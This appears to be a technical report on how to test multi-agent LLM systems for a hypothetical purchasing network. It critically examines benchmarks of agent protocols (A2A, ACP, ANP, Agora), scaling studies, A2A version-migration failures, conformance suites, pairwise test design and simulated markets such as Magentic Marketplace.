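| ACP | 9.66 | 9.60–9.73 | 6.88 | 14.24 |
| A2A | 9.70 | 9.63–9.77 | 6.94 | 15.13 |
| ANP | 11.36 | 11.01–11.72 | 0.24 | 50.10 |
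| Agora | 13.14 | 12.82–13.44 | 0.52 | 28.21 |

ACP and A2A were too close in speed to separate, and both were clearly faster than the other two protocols in this set-up. The intervals are as wide as 1,000 independent requests with this spread would produce, so they reflect variation from one request to the next. They don't show how much the means would change if another team wrote the connecting software or ran the test on a different server. Du and colleagues also report that total running time differed by up to 36.5%, but this follows from the difference in means, because with four workers always busy, the total is 1,000 times the mean divided by four.

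The load was also light. Over A2A, the system finished one question every 2.4 seconds, and no worker could fall behind because each fetched its own work. A supplier in the purchasing network can't choose when announcements arrive, so it can fall behind.

It is also unclear how much of the gap the protocols caused. With four workers, encoding and decoding a message took 4 milliseconds for Agora and 0.13 for ACP, which can't explain a difference of 3.5 seconds. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to work such as maintaining sessions and choosing a routine for each request. That work can only add time, but the fastest answers over ANP and Agora took about half a second or less, while ACP never took less than 6.88 seconds. Since the model and questions were the same, answers that fast suggest that some requests failed, got much shorter replies, or were timed from a different point. A tester who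 sees this should compare the replies before ranking the protocols.

### Killing three agents in eight

The crash scenario puts eight agents in a ring. Each holds one question and a random fragment of text, and the agents can pass a question up to eight steps round the ring to find its answer. Every 120 seconds, the test software kills three agents, which start trying to reconnect two seconds later.

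After the crashes, agents using A2A found answers 98.9% as often as before, compared with 92.4% for ACP, 87.0% for ANP and 81.3% for Agora. But even before any crash, agents found answers to only about 15% of questions under every protocol, although their prompt told them to be generous about what counted as finding one. A2A fell from 14.74% to 14.57%, and Agora from 14.91% to 12.12%. Distinguishing 14.57% from 12.12% with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 questions per protocol, even if the questions were independent, and Du and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates. They treat the measure as a sign that messages still get through, not as a measure of accuracy. Since about 85% of questions failed while every agent was running, crashes can't be the main cause of failure.

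Recovery took 8.05 seconds with ACP and 8.00 with each of the others. According to the appendix, Du and colleagues switched off each protocol's own retries and reconnections and used one shared layer to handle recovery for all four, which may explain why the times are so close. The main text says instead that each protocol kept its own behaviour. If the appendix is right, all four times measure the shared layer rather than the protocols' own recovery.

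Another result supports this. Du and colleagues built a router that chooses a protocol for each scenario. It chose A2A for the crash scenario, and recovery took 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 seconds for A2A without the router. Since both figures are for A2A, something else in the set-up must account for the 1.45-second difference, which is about 30 times the largest difference between protocols.

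The results from the two remaining scenarios also need careful interpretation. On document questions, A2A averaged 9.29 for success and ACP only 5.25, again without intervals. The two protocols carried the same prompts to the same model and were equally fast in the streaming test, so someone would need to find the cause in the logs before attributing such a large gap to the message format. In the security probes, ANP and Agora passed all five categories, while A2A and ACP failed on transport encryption and eavesdropping. But Du and colleagues had configured Agora with strict encryption settings, so its result partly reflects those settings.

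### Choosing the denominator

The 15% discovery rate shows why a tester should check the denominator of a percentage. The announce-and-bid exchange that Lorenzoni and colleagues built is the closest of these test systems to the purchasing network. They report 100% completion for a 12-hour run with 12 bidders, in which 1,612 announcements led to 806 valid bidding rounds. Their two-hour runs have the same two-to-one ratio, with 290 announcements and 145 rounds under one acceptance rule, and 258 and 129 under another.

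The reported percentage evidently counts only the announcements that became valid rounds. Counting every announcement gives 50%, unless the log recorded each one twice. In the two-minute runs under the strictest rule, where the buyer waits for every bid, the log contains no acceptances, so those runs timed only the bidding and not the award. The purchasing network's liveness claim covers every job, so the percentage must be calculated from all the jobs that buyers announced.

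### Extrapolating from 32 agents to 10,000

Du and colleagues also measured how the cost of encoding and decoding a message changes with the number of workers. They fitted a curve of the form a × Nᵇ to each protocol's four measurements, where N is the number of workers. For A2A, the curve is 0.281 × N¹·⁰⁶ milliseconds. The last column extends the curves to the size of the purchasing network:

| Protocol | 4 workers | 8 workers | 16 workers | 32 workers | Curve at 10,000 |
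|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | 0.13 ms | 0.14 ms | 0.16 ms | 0.18 ms | about 0.5 ms |
| A2A | 1.2 ms | 2.5 ms | 5.8 ms | 10.5 ms | about 4.9 s |
| ANP | 1.6 ms | 3.1 ms | 7.2 ms | 14.1 ms | about 6.4 s |
| Agora | 4.0 ms | 8.3 ms | 19.2 ms | 33.6 ms | about 14 s |

If the A2A figure were right, ACP would look 10,000 times better than A2A, and a buyer that sent announcements to 20 suppliers one after another would need 98 seconds of the two-minute limit just to encode them.

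Four data points can't support either conclusion. They cover an eightfold range of group sizes, and the extrapolation extends to a group more than 300 times larger than the largest measured, so small irregularities in the data can greatly change the result. A2A's time grew as N to the power 1.21 between 8 and 16 workers, where N is the number of workers, but as N to the power 0.86 between 16 and 32. Extrapolating from 32 workers to 10,000 gives 11 seconds at the faster growth rate and 1.4 seconds at the slower one.

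Extrapolating the curve also requires a reason to expect it to continue. Encoding a message should take the same time however many other agents exist, so the growth probably comes from the test set-up, where all the workers shared one server and one coordinator. N could therefore stand for either the number of agents per coordinator or the number of programs per machine, and the four measurements fit both. In the purchasing network, the agents would run on the machines of 40 firms, and each buyer would contact 20 candidates at a time. If N is the number of agents per coordinator, the right value is 20, and A2A's overhead is about 7 milliseconds. If N is the number of programs per machine, the answer depends on how each firm hosts its 250 agents.

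At larger sizes, other limits, such as the number of connections a server can keep open, could take over before the curve mattered. Du and colleagues limit their conclusions to moderate scale and say that deployments with hundreds or thousands of agents raise problems their design doesn't yet address. A better test would use separate machines and measure at, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 agents. Before each run, the tester would write down a prediction based on the smaller sizes, so that a wrong curve shows up early.

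### Larger groups with divided information

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied group size from 2 to 100 agents. Each agent holds one slice of the data, and every agent must submit an answer that depends on all the slices. The 30 tasks have three levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks need one agent to collect results from the rest, as in finding the largest number. The middle level mainly needs exchanges between neighbours, as in computing a running total. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list spread over the whole group, any agent may need information from any other.

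The agents communicated by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files. Combining these three methods with six group sizes and three open-weight models gives 54 configurations, and running every task once in each gives 1,620 experiments.

On the hardest tasks, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a success rate of 36% with two agents, 10% with ten and zero with 50 or 100. On the easiest tasks, its success rate fell from 85% with two agents to 41% with 100. The agents often had part of the answer when they failed. With 50 or more agents on the hardest tasks, they still earned 8% to 16% in partial credit. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to combine information that the agents had already gathered.

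A low partial-credit score on the hardest tasks doesn't prove that any coordination took place. The score depends on the longest part of the answer that is in the right order, skipping misplaced items, so a randomly shuffled list of 500 numbers would score about 8%. The easiest tasks provide better evidence of coordination, because DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88% in partial credit on them and only 62% in success.

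Liu and colleagues also report that communication becomes sparser as groups grow. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent 2.8 messages for every ordered pair of agents in groups of two, and 0.14 in groups of 100. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, so messages per pair can fall even when each agent sends more. Each agent sent about 3 messages in a group of two and about 14 in groups of 20 and 100, even though a group of 100 holds five times as many slices as a group of 20.

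The amount of data grew with the size of the group, so a hundred agents faced a problem 50 times as large as two agents did. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent. With GPT-OSS-120B on the hardest tasks, the single agent succeeded in 80% of cases with the amount of data meant for two agents, 27% with the amount for 50 and 10% with the amount for 100. Groups of those sizes succeeded in 41%, 0% and 0%. The decline is thus due partly to coordination and partly to the larger problem. Dividing a fixed amount of data among more and more agents would separate the two effects.

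The hardest level also demands more than the purchasing network needs. Each buyer decides alone, so the agents don't all have to know the outcome of every job. Comparing 20 bids is more like the easiest level, where DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 66% of the time in groups of 20. That rate is still far too low for placing orders, so ordinary code should compare prices wherever the bids are structured data.

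### When coordination helps

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked when a team of agents does better than a single agent. They tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. They held prompts and tools constant and matched the total number of tokens at about 4,800 per trial, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens to use than an agent working alone.

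The teams usually had three agents, plus an orchestrator in some designs, though a side experiment used up to nine agents. In the decentralised design, three agents read one another's work and debated it for three rounds. This is very different from an open network, where agents trade with others they don't know.

The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news, a team with an orchestrator raised average success from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%, and the decentralised team reached 61%. On a Minecraft planning task, average success fell from 57% for one agent to 33% for the decentralised team and 17% for agents that worked without communicating, a relative loss of 70% for the latter. Each step in the planning task depended on the one before, and the teams used their budget dividing up work that one agent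 could finish in three moves. The average change across all six sets of tasks was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to predict success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and various measures of coordination. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, meaning that it predicted about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting. Always guessing the average would score 0%. The full equation has 20 parameters. A version with only 4, covering the model's ability, the tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the coordination measures and their interactions added very little.

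The equation is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting a success rate. It identified the best design for 87% of held-out configurations from the same sets of tasks. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on a web-browsing task, it predicted for each model that the most elaborate design, with both an orchestrator and messages between peers, would perform best, and was wrong each time.

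The best-supported finding is that coordination helps less when a single agent is already good at the task. When a single agent succeeded more than roughly 45% of the time, adding others tended to bring no gain. This matters to a firm that can choose between one agent and several, but the purchasing network doesn't have that choice, because its 40 firms need a protocol whether or not one agent could do all the work better.

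### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues use two measures of how much teams multiply errors, and the results differ widely. By the first, the factor is 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for agents that don't communicate. By the second, it is about 1.1 to 1.3.

The larger figures estimate how much extra work the coordination failures caused, based on token counts from the records of each run. The smaller figures are the share of tasks the team failed divided by the share a single agent failed. The two can differ because a team can waste a lot of effort on a mistake and still finish the task.

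"17 times" cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks. Single agents failed 53% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. The averages over all tasks give a ratio of about 1.2 for agents that don't communicate and just under 1 for decentralised teams. For the purchasing network, the ratio of failed tasks would be a better guide to wrong or missing orders, and the token measure would be a better guide to the bill.

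### Failures that small teams already have

Many coordination failures can occur without a large population of agents. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 such failures in three groups: faults in specifying the task or the roles, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. Kim and colleagues based their error analysis on it.

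In one Minecraft team, an orchestrator specified its agents' jobs badly. Only the third agent's job was necessary. The orchestrator told the first agent to look up a recipe, which was instant, and the second to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

Misalignment includes misread messages, clashing assignments and agents that disagree about the current state. Kim and colleagues recorded these failures at a rate of 1.8% in teams with an orchestrator, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in teams that combined both arrangements. Communication also prevented errors. Agents left out facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1% when they worked separately and 11.2% when they debated. If 3.2% of the purchasing network's jobs had a coordination failure, there would be 320 failures an hour. A rate that looks tolerable in a trial of 50 jobs could therefore overwhelm the people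 who handle complaints.

Agents often made checking errors in the runs Liu and colleagues examined. In 37% of runs, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 29%, an agent had all the data but still computed a wrong result, which was sometimes off by one. In 30%, agents ended with conflicting answers. Many runs had more than one of these problems. The sample included large groups, but even two GPT-OSS-120B agents did 15% to 49% worse than one agent with the same data, depending on the difficulty.

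*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact, misrouted message or wrong tool call can spread through later rounds until nobody can tell where it began. A tester should look for these errors before paying for a large trial, because they are far easier to trace in a small one. With three agents, a person can read the whole exchange and see, for example, whether the supplier agent misread the request or the buyer agent misread the quotation, which a final score alone would not show.

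### Results that depend on the model

In tests by Liu and colleagues, the choice of model made more difference than the communication method. Average success ranged from 8% for Qwen3-Next to 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1, while no model gained more than 9 percentage points from switching between direct messages, broadcasts and shared files. The best method also varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with broadcasts (40%, against 39% for direct messages), while GPT-OSS-120B did best with direct messages (20%) and worst with broadcasts (14%).

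Kim and colleagues checked five of their findings on each of three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the findings held in 11 of the 15 checks. Orchestrated or decentralised teams remained the best designs. But agents that worked without communicating did 22% worse than a single agent when both used GPT-5.2, and 11% better when both used Gemini 3.0 Pro. The best team size also varied. Performance peaked at seven agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and at fewer in decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

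Du and colleagues report that their ranking of protocols by latency stayed the same with GPT-4o and a Gemini model. But the figures they give for this check range from 0.1 to 4 milliseconds and nearly match the encoding times for four workers. Ordinary code does the encoding, so changing the model should hardly affect it. The check therefore doesn't show whether the ranking by full response time, which was 9 to 13 seconds, would stay the same with a different model.

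Even the newest models in these tests were about a year old by December 2026, and most were older. The success rates are the figures most likely to be out of date, and the zero success rate at 50 agents is a result for the models tested, not a permanent limit. Better models could also shrink the gains from teamwork, since a single agent could handle more tasks well enough alone. Message counts and encoding overhead depend much less on the model. A firm that wants to reuse a published ranking can start by testing two protocols with two current models on its own recorded jobs. If the better protocol changes with the model, the firm should test every model family it expects in the network.

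## Testing agents built by different parties together

Agents built from the same code share its mistakes. Suppose a supplier's agent marks a finished task "done" where the specification requires "completed". A buyer's agent built from the same code will also look for "done", so every order between the two succeeds. The fault appears only when a buyer's agent from another firm waits for "completed" and never receives it.

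### Where agents can disagree

Unlike agents can disagree at any of six layers:

| Layer | Example from the purchasing network | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | The buyer supports only gRPC, the supplier only JSON-RPC (two of A2A's three transports) | No connection |
| Message format | The supplier sends a list where the buyer expects a single object | A parsing error or an empty field |
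| Protocol version | The buyer waits for a state name that the new version has replaced | A task that never seems to end |
| Identity and permission | The supplier requires a login method that the buyer's software has dropped | A refusal |
| Meaning of terms | The buyer's prices include tax and the supplier's don't | A valid quotation with the wrong total |
| The model's reading | One model reads "2,000 hinges, in pairs" as 2,000 hinges, another as 4,000 | A valid order for the wrong quantity |

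A failed connection or login stops the exchange immediately, but format checks can't find a wrong total or quantity because every parser accepts the message containing it.

Existing protocols do little to help agents agree on what a message means. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 protocols and found increasingly mature support for transport and message structure, but developers handle meaning in prompts and wrapper code. They give the example of an instruction to book a flight to Springfield, which a human travel agent would respond to by asking which Springfield. A2A lets a supplier's agent pause a task and request input, but the model must first detect the ambiguity.

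Testers can measure this with a set of orders whose correct readings they agreed beforehand, including some for which the supplier's agent should ask for clarification. The agent returns its reading as separate fields for item, quantity, unit, currency, tax and date, and ordinary code compares these with the agreed reading. Comparing the two agents only with each other would miss mistakes they share, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents from the same model family agree more often than agents from different ones.

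### From A2A 0.3 to 1.0

Format changes alone can cause many failures between agents built for different versions of a protocol, as A2A's latest major version shows. Version 0.3 labelled each part of a message with a "kind" field set to "text", "file" or "data". Version 1.0 drops the label, and the receiver identifies the content by which field is present. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, the project's list of changes, the state "completed" became "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED", and the operation "message/send" became "SendMessage". The agent card's single address moved into a list of interfaces, each with its own protocol version. Status updates no longer include a flag to mark the last one, so the stream closes to signal the end. Version 1.0 also removed two login methods that current security guidance advises against.

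A strict 0.3 parser rejects a 1.0 message with an error, but a looser one can fail silently. The old code in the project's migration examples checks whether "kind" equals "text", then "file", then "data". A new message part has no "kind", so every check fails and the code continues without any content. A buyer's agent written this way would read a quotation as empty, report no error and keep waiting for "completed".

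In the other direction, the failure is only partial. The new example code looks for fields named "text", "url", "raw" or "data", so it reads old text and data parts correctly. But an old file part keeps its address inside a nested "file" object, which the new code skips. A test that sent only text would pass, even though the supplier would lose the technical drawing attached to an order.

A2A's software libraries can translate between versions. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* tested both versions of the Python client against three servers:

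| | 0.3 server | 1.0 server, compatibility off | 1.0 server, compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 client | Works | Fails | Works |
| 1.0 client | Works | Works | Works |

The one failure was easy to notice. The old client fetched the new card, found no address where it expected one, and stopped with an error before sending anything. But compatibility is off by default, so any supplier that upgrades without changing its settings locks out every old client. Turning it on requires changing both the card and the server. An engineer who changed only the card would advertise a version that the server couldn't read.

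The agent in this test answered every message with the same line of text, so the five successes don't cover files, streams or push notifications. They also don't cover clients that skip the card. Google's Gemini Enterprise platform, for example, stores a copy of each card at registration, and someone has to update that copy after an upgrade. A buyer with an old stored card would get past the point where the test failed and send a message in the old format to an upgraded server. Push notifications create a similar problem. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* says the Java library formats them for the version in use when the client registered. A buyer that upgrades its parser halfway through a long job will still receive notifications in the old format.

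Developers can also disagree about what version 1.0 specifies. The project's list of changes names one kind of update "taskStatusUpdate", but an early 1.0 release of the Python library sent "statusUpdate". A parser written from the list would ignore every such update from that library. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats a single machine-readable file as the authoritative definition, so developers can avoid these mismatches by generating their parsers from that file.

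Fleets will mix protocol versions for some time. The Agentic AI Foundation notes in the second part of its guide that the JavaScript library reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze. Vectara's vendor documentation, *A2A Protocol*, still describes version 0.3 cards and messages.

### What conformance tests leave out

A conformance test checks one implementation against the written specification. The version 0.3 edition of a2aproject's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* describes A2A's test suite, which sends requests to a running server. The mandatory tests cover the core operations. Other tests apply only to features listed on the server's card, and some check that the server behaves the same way over every transport it offers.

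A server can fail the suite's tests of simultaneous requests, unusual characters and error recovery and still count as compliant, although a supplier with 20 announcements an hour needs to pass them. To earn the suite's "production-ready" rating, a server must pass every mandatory test but only 85% of the tests for features it advertises, so it could advertise streaming, fail a streaming test and still earn the rating. Some tests also exercise code written only for testing, because the server must recognise certain test identifiers and keep those tasks running for a set time.

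MCP's suite tests clients and servers one at a time, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*. *SDK Tiers* requires a library to pass 100% of the tests for the top tier and 80% for the second. The pass rate excludes disputed and pending tests, experimental features, and compatibility with older versions unless the library claims to support them. A library with a perfect score may therefore fail to work with an agent on an older version, which is the case that matters most when agents run different versions.

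Under a newer rule, each requirement in a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) needs a test in the suite, or a stated reason for having none, before the change becomes final. The MCP project adopted the rule partly because tests written late had sometimes shown that two supposedly compliant libraries behaved differently. The rule doesn't cover changes that were already final or behaviour that no other party can observe.

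Inspecting source code finds omissions that no test scenario triggers. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) inspected the code of MCP's ten official libraries and found 1,270 cases where a library did not implement a clause of the specification. Many may be harmless, since the study needed a further step to pick out those that could affect security. *MCPGuard* (2026) compares the specification with the code of the Python and TypeScript libraries, and also examines whether gaps in a library carry over to the applications built on it. If they do, firms that share a library also share its gaps, and tests among those firms may never expose them. A buyer can't inspect a supplier's private code, so it has to test its own agent with the supplier's.

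### Independent implementations that work together

An interoperability test runs two or more separate implementations of a protocol against each other. Two agents can both conform to the protocol and still fail to connect, for instance when they support different transports. Agents that don't conform can still work together if they deviate in the same way, such as by both using "done" where the protocol specifies another term.

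The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards. Under its 1996 rules, a proposed standard could advance to the next stage only when at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, worked together. Every option and feature had to meet this requirement or be removed. The current rules, from 2011, still require two independent implementations for a full Internet Standard. MCP's rule is weaker in this respect, because it requires a test that passes on one reference implementation.

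Agents built by different firms can be less independent than they appear, because they may share code. If 30 of the purchasing network's 40 firms build on A2A's Python library, their agents share one implementation of the message format, even if their owners and models differ. A test client can also share code with the agent it tests. A2A Protocol's *Meet the A2A CLI* (2026) introduces an official command-line client, after separate clients had developed different commands and output. The official client builds on the Go library, so a firm whose agent uses that library needs to test with a different client as well.

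A2A also has an interoperability suite, the Integration Test Kit. According to a2aproject's *ITK* (2026), the kit gives the first agent a set of nested instructions. Each agent carries out its own step, finds the next agent's card and forwards the remaining instructions. The route covers every ordered pair of agents exactly once, and the final reply contains a trace of it. In May 2026 the kit had four ready-made agents (Python and Go, each in versions 0.3 and 1.0), which form 12 ordered pairs. Checks on error handling, agent cards and message structure were still listed as future work.

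Just preparing a library for such tests can expose faults. Before the Java library was added to the kit in June, its developers had to correct its handling of streams, gRPC calls and file contents, as kabir (2026) records in *fix*.

The kit's streaming test also shows how a test can pass for the wrong reason. In *ITK*, the developer zeroasterisk reported that the test program used the 0.3 library, which couldn't read the streaming events that 1.0 agents sent. The test still passed because it checked only for a token in the final combined result, not the individual events. When zeroasterisk added an agent written in Elixir, that agent had to hide its ability to stream because other agents in the chain would have failed to parse its events. Testers can catch such mistakes by sending a deliberately broken event and confirming that the test fails.

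### Choosing among 465 pairings

Five model families, three frameworks (libraries for building agents) and two A2A versions give 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 variants. These form 30 × 31 ÷ 2 = 465 pairings, including each variant with itself, or 30 × 30 = 900 if we count which variant is the buyer and which is the supplier. The roles matter here because an old buyer can fail with a new supplier even when a new buyer works with an old one.

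The model has little effect on how ordinary code parses a message, so testers can check formats using agents that return fixed replies. Three frameworks, each in two versions, give 6 kinds of client. There are 9 kinds of server, because each 1.0 server needs testing with compatibility on and off, which makes 54 client-server pairs. Testing each pair over three transports, with separate tests for text, a file and structured data, takes 486 short tests. These use no tokens, so a firm can run them all after every upgrade.

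Tests with real models cost more, so testers can use pairwise coverage instead of testing every combination of settings. Each test has six settings: the model, framework and version for both the buyer and the supplier. Pairwise coverage means that any two values of different settings occur together in at least one test, such as a buyer on the third model and a supplier on version 0.3. There are 162 such pairs, and covering them takes at least 25 tests because the buyer's and supplier's models can combine in 25 ways.

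Twenty-five tests are also enough. The schedule numbers the models from 0 to 4 and has one test for each combination of a buyer's model b and a supplier's model s. The remainders when b+s, b+2s, b+3s and b+4s are divided by 5 determine, in order, the buyer's framework, the supplier's framework, the buyer's version and the supplier's version. For each of these four settings, a fixed list matches the remainders to the options and uses every option at least once. Across the 25 tests, any two of the six numbers (b, s and the four remainders) take each possible pair of values exactly once, so every pair of settings is tested.

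Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that occurs only with a particular combination of three settings. For example, two models and the buyer's version can combine in 50 ways, and 25 tests cover only half of them. Covering every set of three would take at least 75 tests. Testers should add the combinations that will handle the most orders and any that have failed before.

Each combination also needs repeated runs, because a language model's answers vary. If 20 runs produce no failures, that rules out only failure rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure per combination, or 7,500 for all 25.

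### Teams of mixed models

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether mixing models helps or hurts. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams, each with a warrior, a forager and a miner, and compared each team's score with the average its three models achieved when each worked with copies of itself. All six teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. But most scored higher on the basic tasks, and five of the six finished within 0.8 points of their baseline overall. Some teams used the same models in different roles, so the six lower coordination scores are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

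*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) used one model to plan a task and another to carry it out. On a benchmark called MCP-Atlas, with GPT-5.4 as the planner, accuracy depended heavily on the second model:

| Model carrying out GPT-5.4's plan | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% |

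Mixed teams had the highest score on every benchmark in the paper. But if six models can each fill either role, 30 of the 36 possible teams are mixed, so the best team would usually be mixed even if mixing made no difference. With GPT-5.4 as the planner, only one of the five mixed teams beat the uniform team. Claude's low score under GPT-5.4 could reflect a mismatch with that model's plans or a general weakness at carrying out plans in this set-up. Comparing that score with Claude's scores under other planners would help distinguish between these explanations.

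Mixing models helps more clearly when the agents all answer the same question and then vote or debate. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixture of models beat the best single model by up to 14.28 percentage points on a formal logic test, with eight agents. Different models make different mistakes, so voting can correct some of them.

Buyers and suppliers each act on what the other wrote, rather than voting on a common answer. The agents in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) did the same. Two agents received copies of one maze, with about half the cells hidden in each copy, and had to agree on a route. Across 32 models, those that solved mazes well alone did worse when paired with a copy of themselves, so two agents running the same model can also coordinate badly. When the models differed, the result depended heavily on which agent spoke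 first. Another model extracted the agreed route from the conversation, so the scores leave out any failures that stricter software would have had with unclear notation.

The purchasing network therefore needs tests of each pair of models in both directions, with uniform pairs for comparison. The 25-test schedule includes all of these, but frameworks and versions also change from test to test, so testers would have to hold them fixed to measure the effect of the models alone.

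### How much to tolerate

An agent that receives a malformed message can reject it or try to interpret it. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, argued that software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. Tolerance keeps a network running while its members upgrade at different speeds, which matters in a decentralised network because nobody can order 40 firms to upgrade on the same day. For example, a buyer that accepts both "completed" and "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" can keep trading with suppliers that use the old version.

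*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023), an Internet Architecture Board document by Martin Thomson and David Schinazi, argues that tolerating malformed messages removes the sender's reason to correct them. Once enough suppliers send the same malformed message, new buyers have to accept it too, and the fault becomes part of an unwritten protocol. The document argues for actively maintaining protocols instead.

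A2A already has at least one such dialect. The vendor Clix documents a version 1 interface that drops the "kind" field and adopts the new operation names, but keeps role and state names in lower case. A client that accepts only the specified names would never recognise that a Clix task had completed. If client developers each add an exception for the lower-case names, Clix has less reason to change them. Lane blames many of the faulty agent cards on the lack of a tool to tell their publishers that something was wrong.

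Language models can hide incompatibilities between agents because they can often infer what a malformed message means. Their interpretations may differ between models, or between runs of the same model. A network can therefore appear to handle a dialect of the protocol until one firm changes its model.

Tolerance does less harm when it follows a declared rule. A2A's compatibility layers translate a message according to its protocol version, and the Java library treats a request with no version as 0.3, as Quarkus explains. This behaviour is predictable enough to test. Test tools should be strict, because a tolerant tool hides the faults it is meant to find. Of zeroasterisk's proposed fixes for the streaming test, running separate tests for each version with matching parsers is therefore safer than making one parser accept both formats.

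In live use, a supplier's agent can safely ignore an unknown optional field, but it should reject an order with no currency, even if its model could guess one. The error should name the missing field so the buyer's developers know what to fix.

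## Simulating large populations and checking the simulation

A simulation lets a tester run thousands of agents without recruiting 40 firms. At the prices assumed earlier, an hour of bids from all 10,000 agents in the purchasing network would cost about $400, but ten day-long runs under each of 20 settings would cost $1.92 million. Testers therefore usually simplify the agents, the world around them, or both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour.

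### Four kinds of simulated agent

The kind of simulated agent that needs the least computing power is a rule-based stand-in, a short program that might bid cost plus 10% whenever an item is in stock. It exchanges the same messages as a real agent, so it can be used to test message counts, queues and time-outs. However, it can't misread an announcement or be swayed by a sales pitch. Lorenzoni and colleagues, whose bidders were scripts, argue that replacing the scripts with language models would leave the message flow unchanged. Even if that is right, their delays of a few milliseconds would not apply, because a model can take seconds to write a bid.

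A small language model can also replace a large one. It still reads and writes free text, so misunderstandings remain possible, but they may differ from the large model's.

Testers can instead store a model's response probabilities. They put the same situation to the model many times, record how often it gives each answer, and let simulated agents draw their answers from the resulting table. Researchers have used this method to study how agents settle on a shared name. Suppose a supplier's decision depends on 10,000 combinations of price, stock and competition. Asking the model about each combination 100 times would use 2 billion tokens and cost $2,000, and later runs would cost almost nothing. But if the model makes a mistake 1% of the time in each situation, the table would omit that mistake from about 37% of situations, because it would never appear in the 100 answers. In the real network,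 with 200,000 bids an hour, agents would make that mistake about 2,000 times an hour.

Another weakness of recorded behaviour is that it reflects the conditions at the time, as Floyd and Paxson (2001) explain in *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet*. Computers send data more slowly when they detect congestion, so replaying recorded internet traffic in a busier simulated network gives plausible but wrong results. Floyd and Paxson advise recording what data each source had to send and letting the simulated network determine the timing. For the purchasing network, the table should likewise store how a supplier's bid depends on its workload, because a replayed log of last month's bids would show the same prices however busy the suppliers became.

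The most faithful method runs full language-model agents in an artificial world. If they have the same models, prompts and tools as the live agents, only the world is simulated. Testers can also mix methods, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats how to divide behaviour between models and rules as a central design question. In the purchasing network, 100 full agents could trade with 9,900 stand-ins. That would test how a full agent copes with a busy market, but would miss any effect that needs thousands of full agents.

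### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's artificial market of full language-model agents. The experiments used up to 100 custom等agents and 300 business agents, and the businesses were invented restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. The score is the value of the order to the customer minus its price, and an order that misses any requirement has no value. The team ran each experiment five times.

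When the agents received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. They scored lower with an ordinary search tool, and longer lists of results lowered scores further. Going from 3 results to 100 cut the total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

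The agents also strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although for GPT-4.1 among the contractors it was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). They conclude that speed matters more than quality. The selection rates alone don't establish this, because a customer who takes the first of several equally good offers loses nothing. A test in which the best offer always came last would measure the loss directly.

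For the purchasing network, this casts doubt on the assumption that a buyer who asks 20 suppliers gets the best of 20 bids. A buyer whose model reads bids as they arrive may get the first bid instead of the best one. Ordinary code could hold all bids until the deadline, then pass them to the model in random order. A simulation could compare the two designs.

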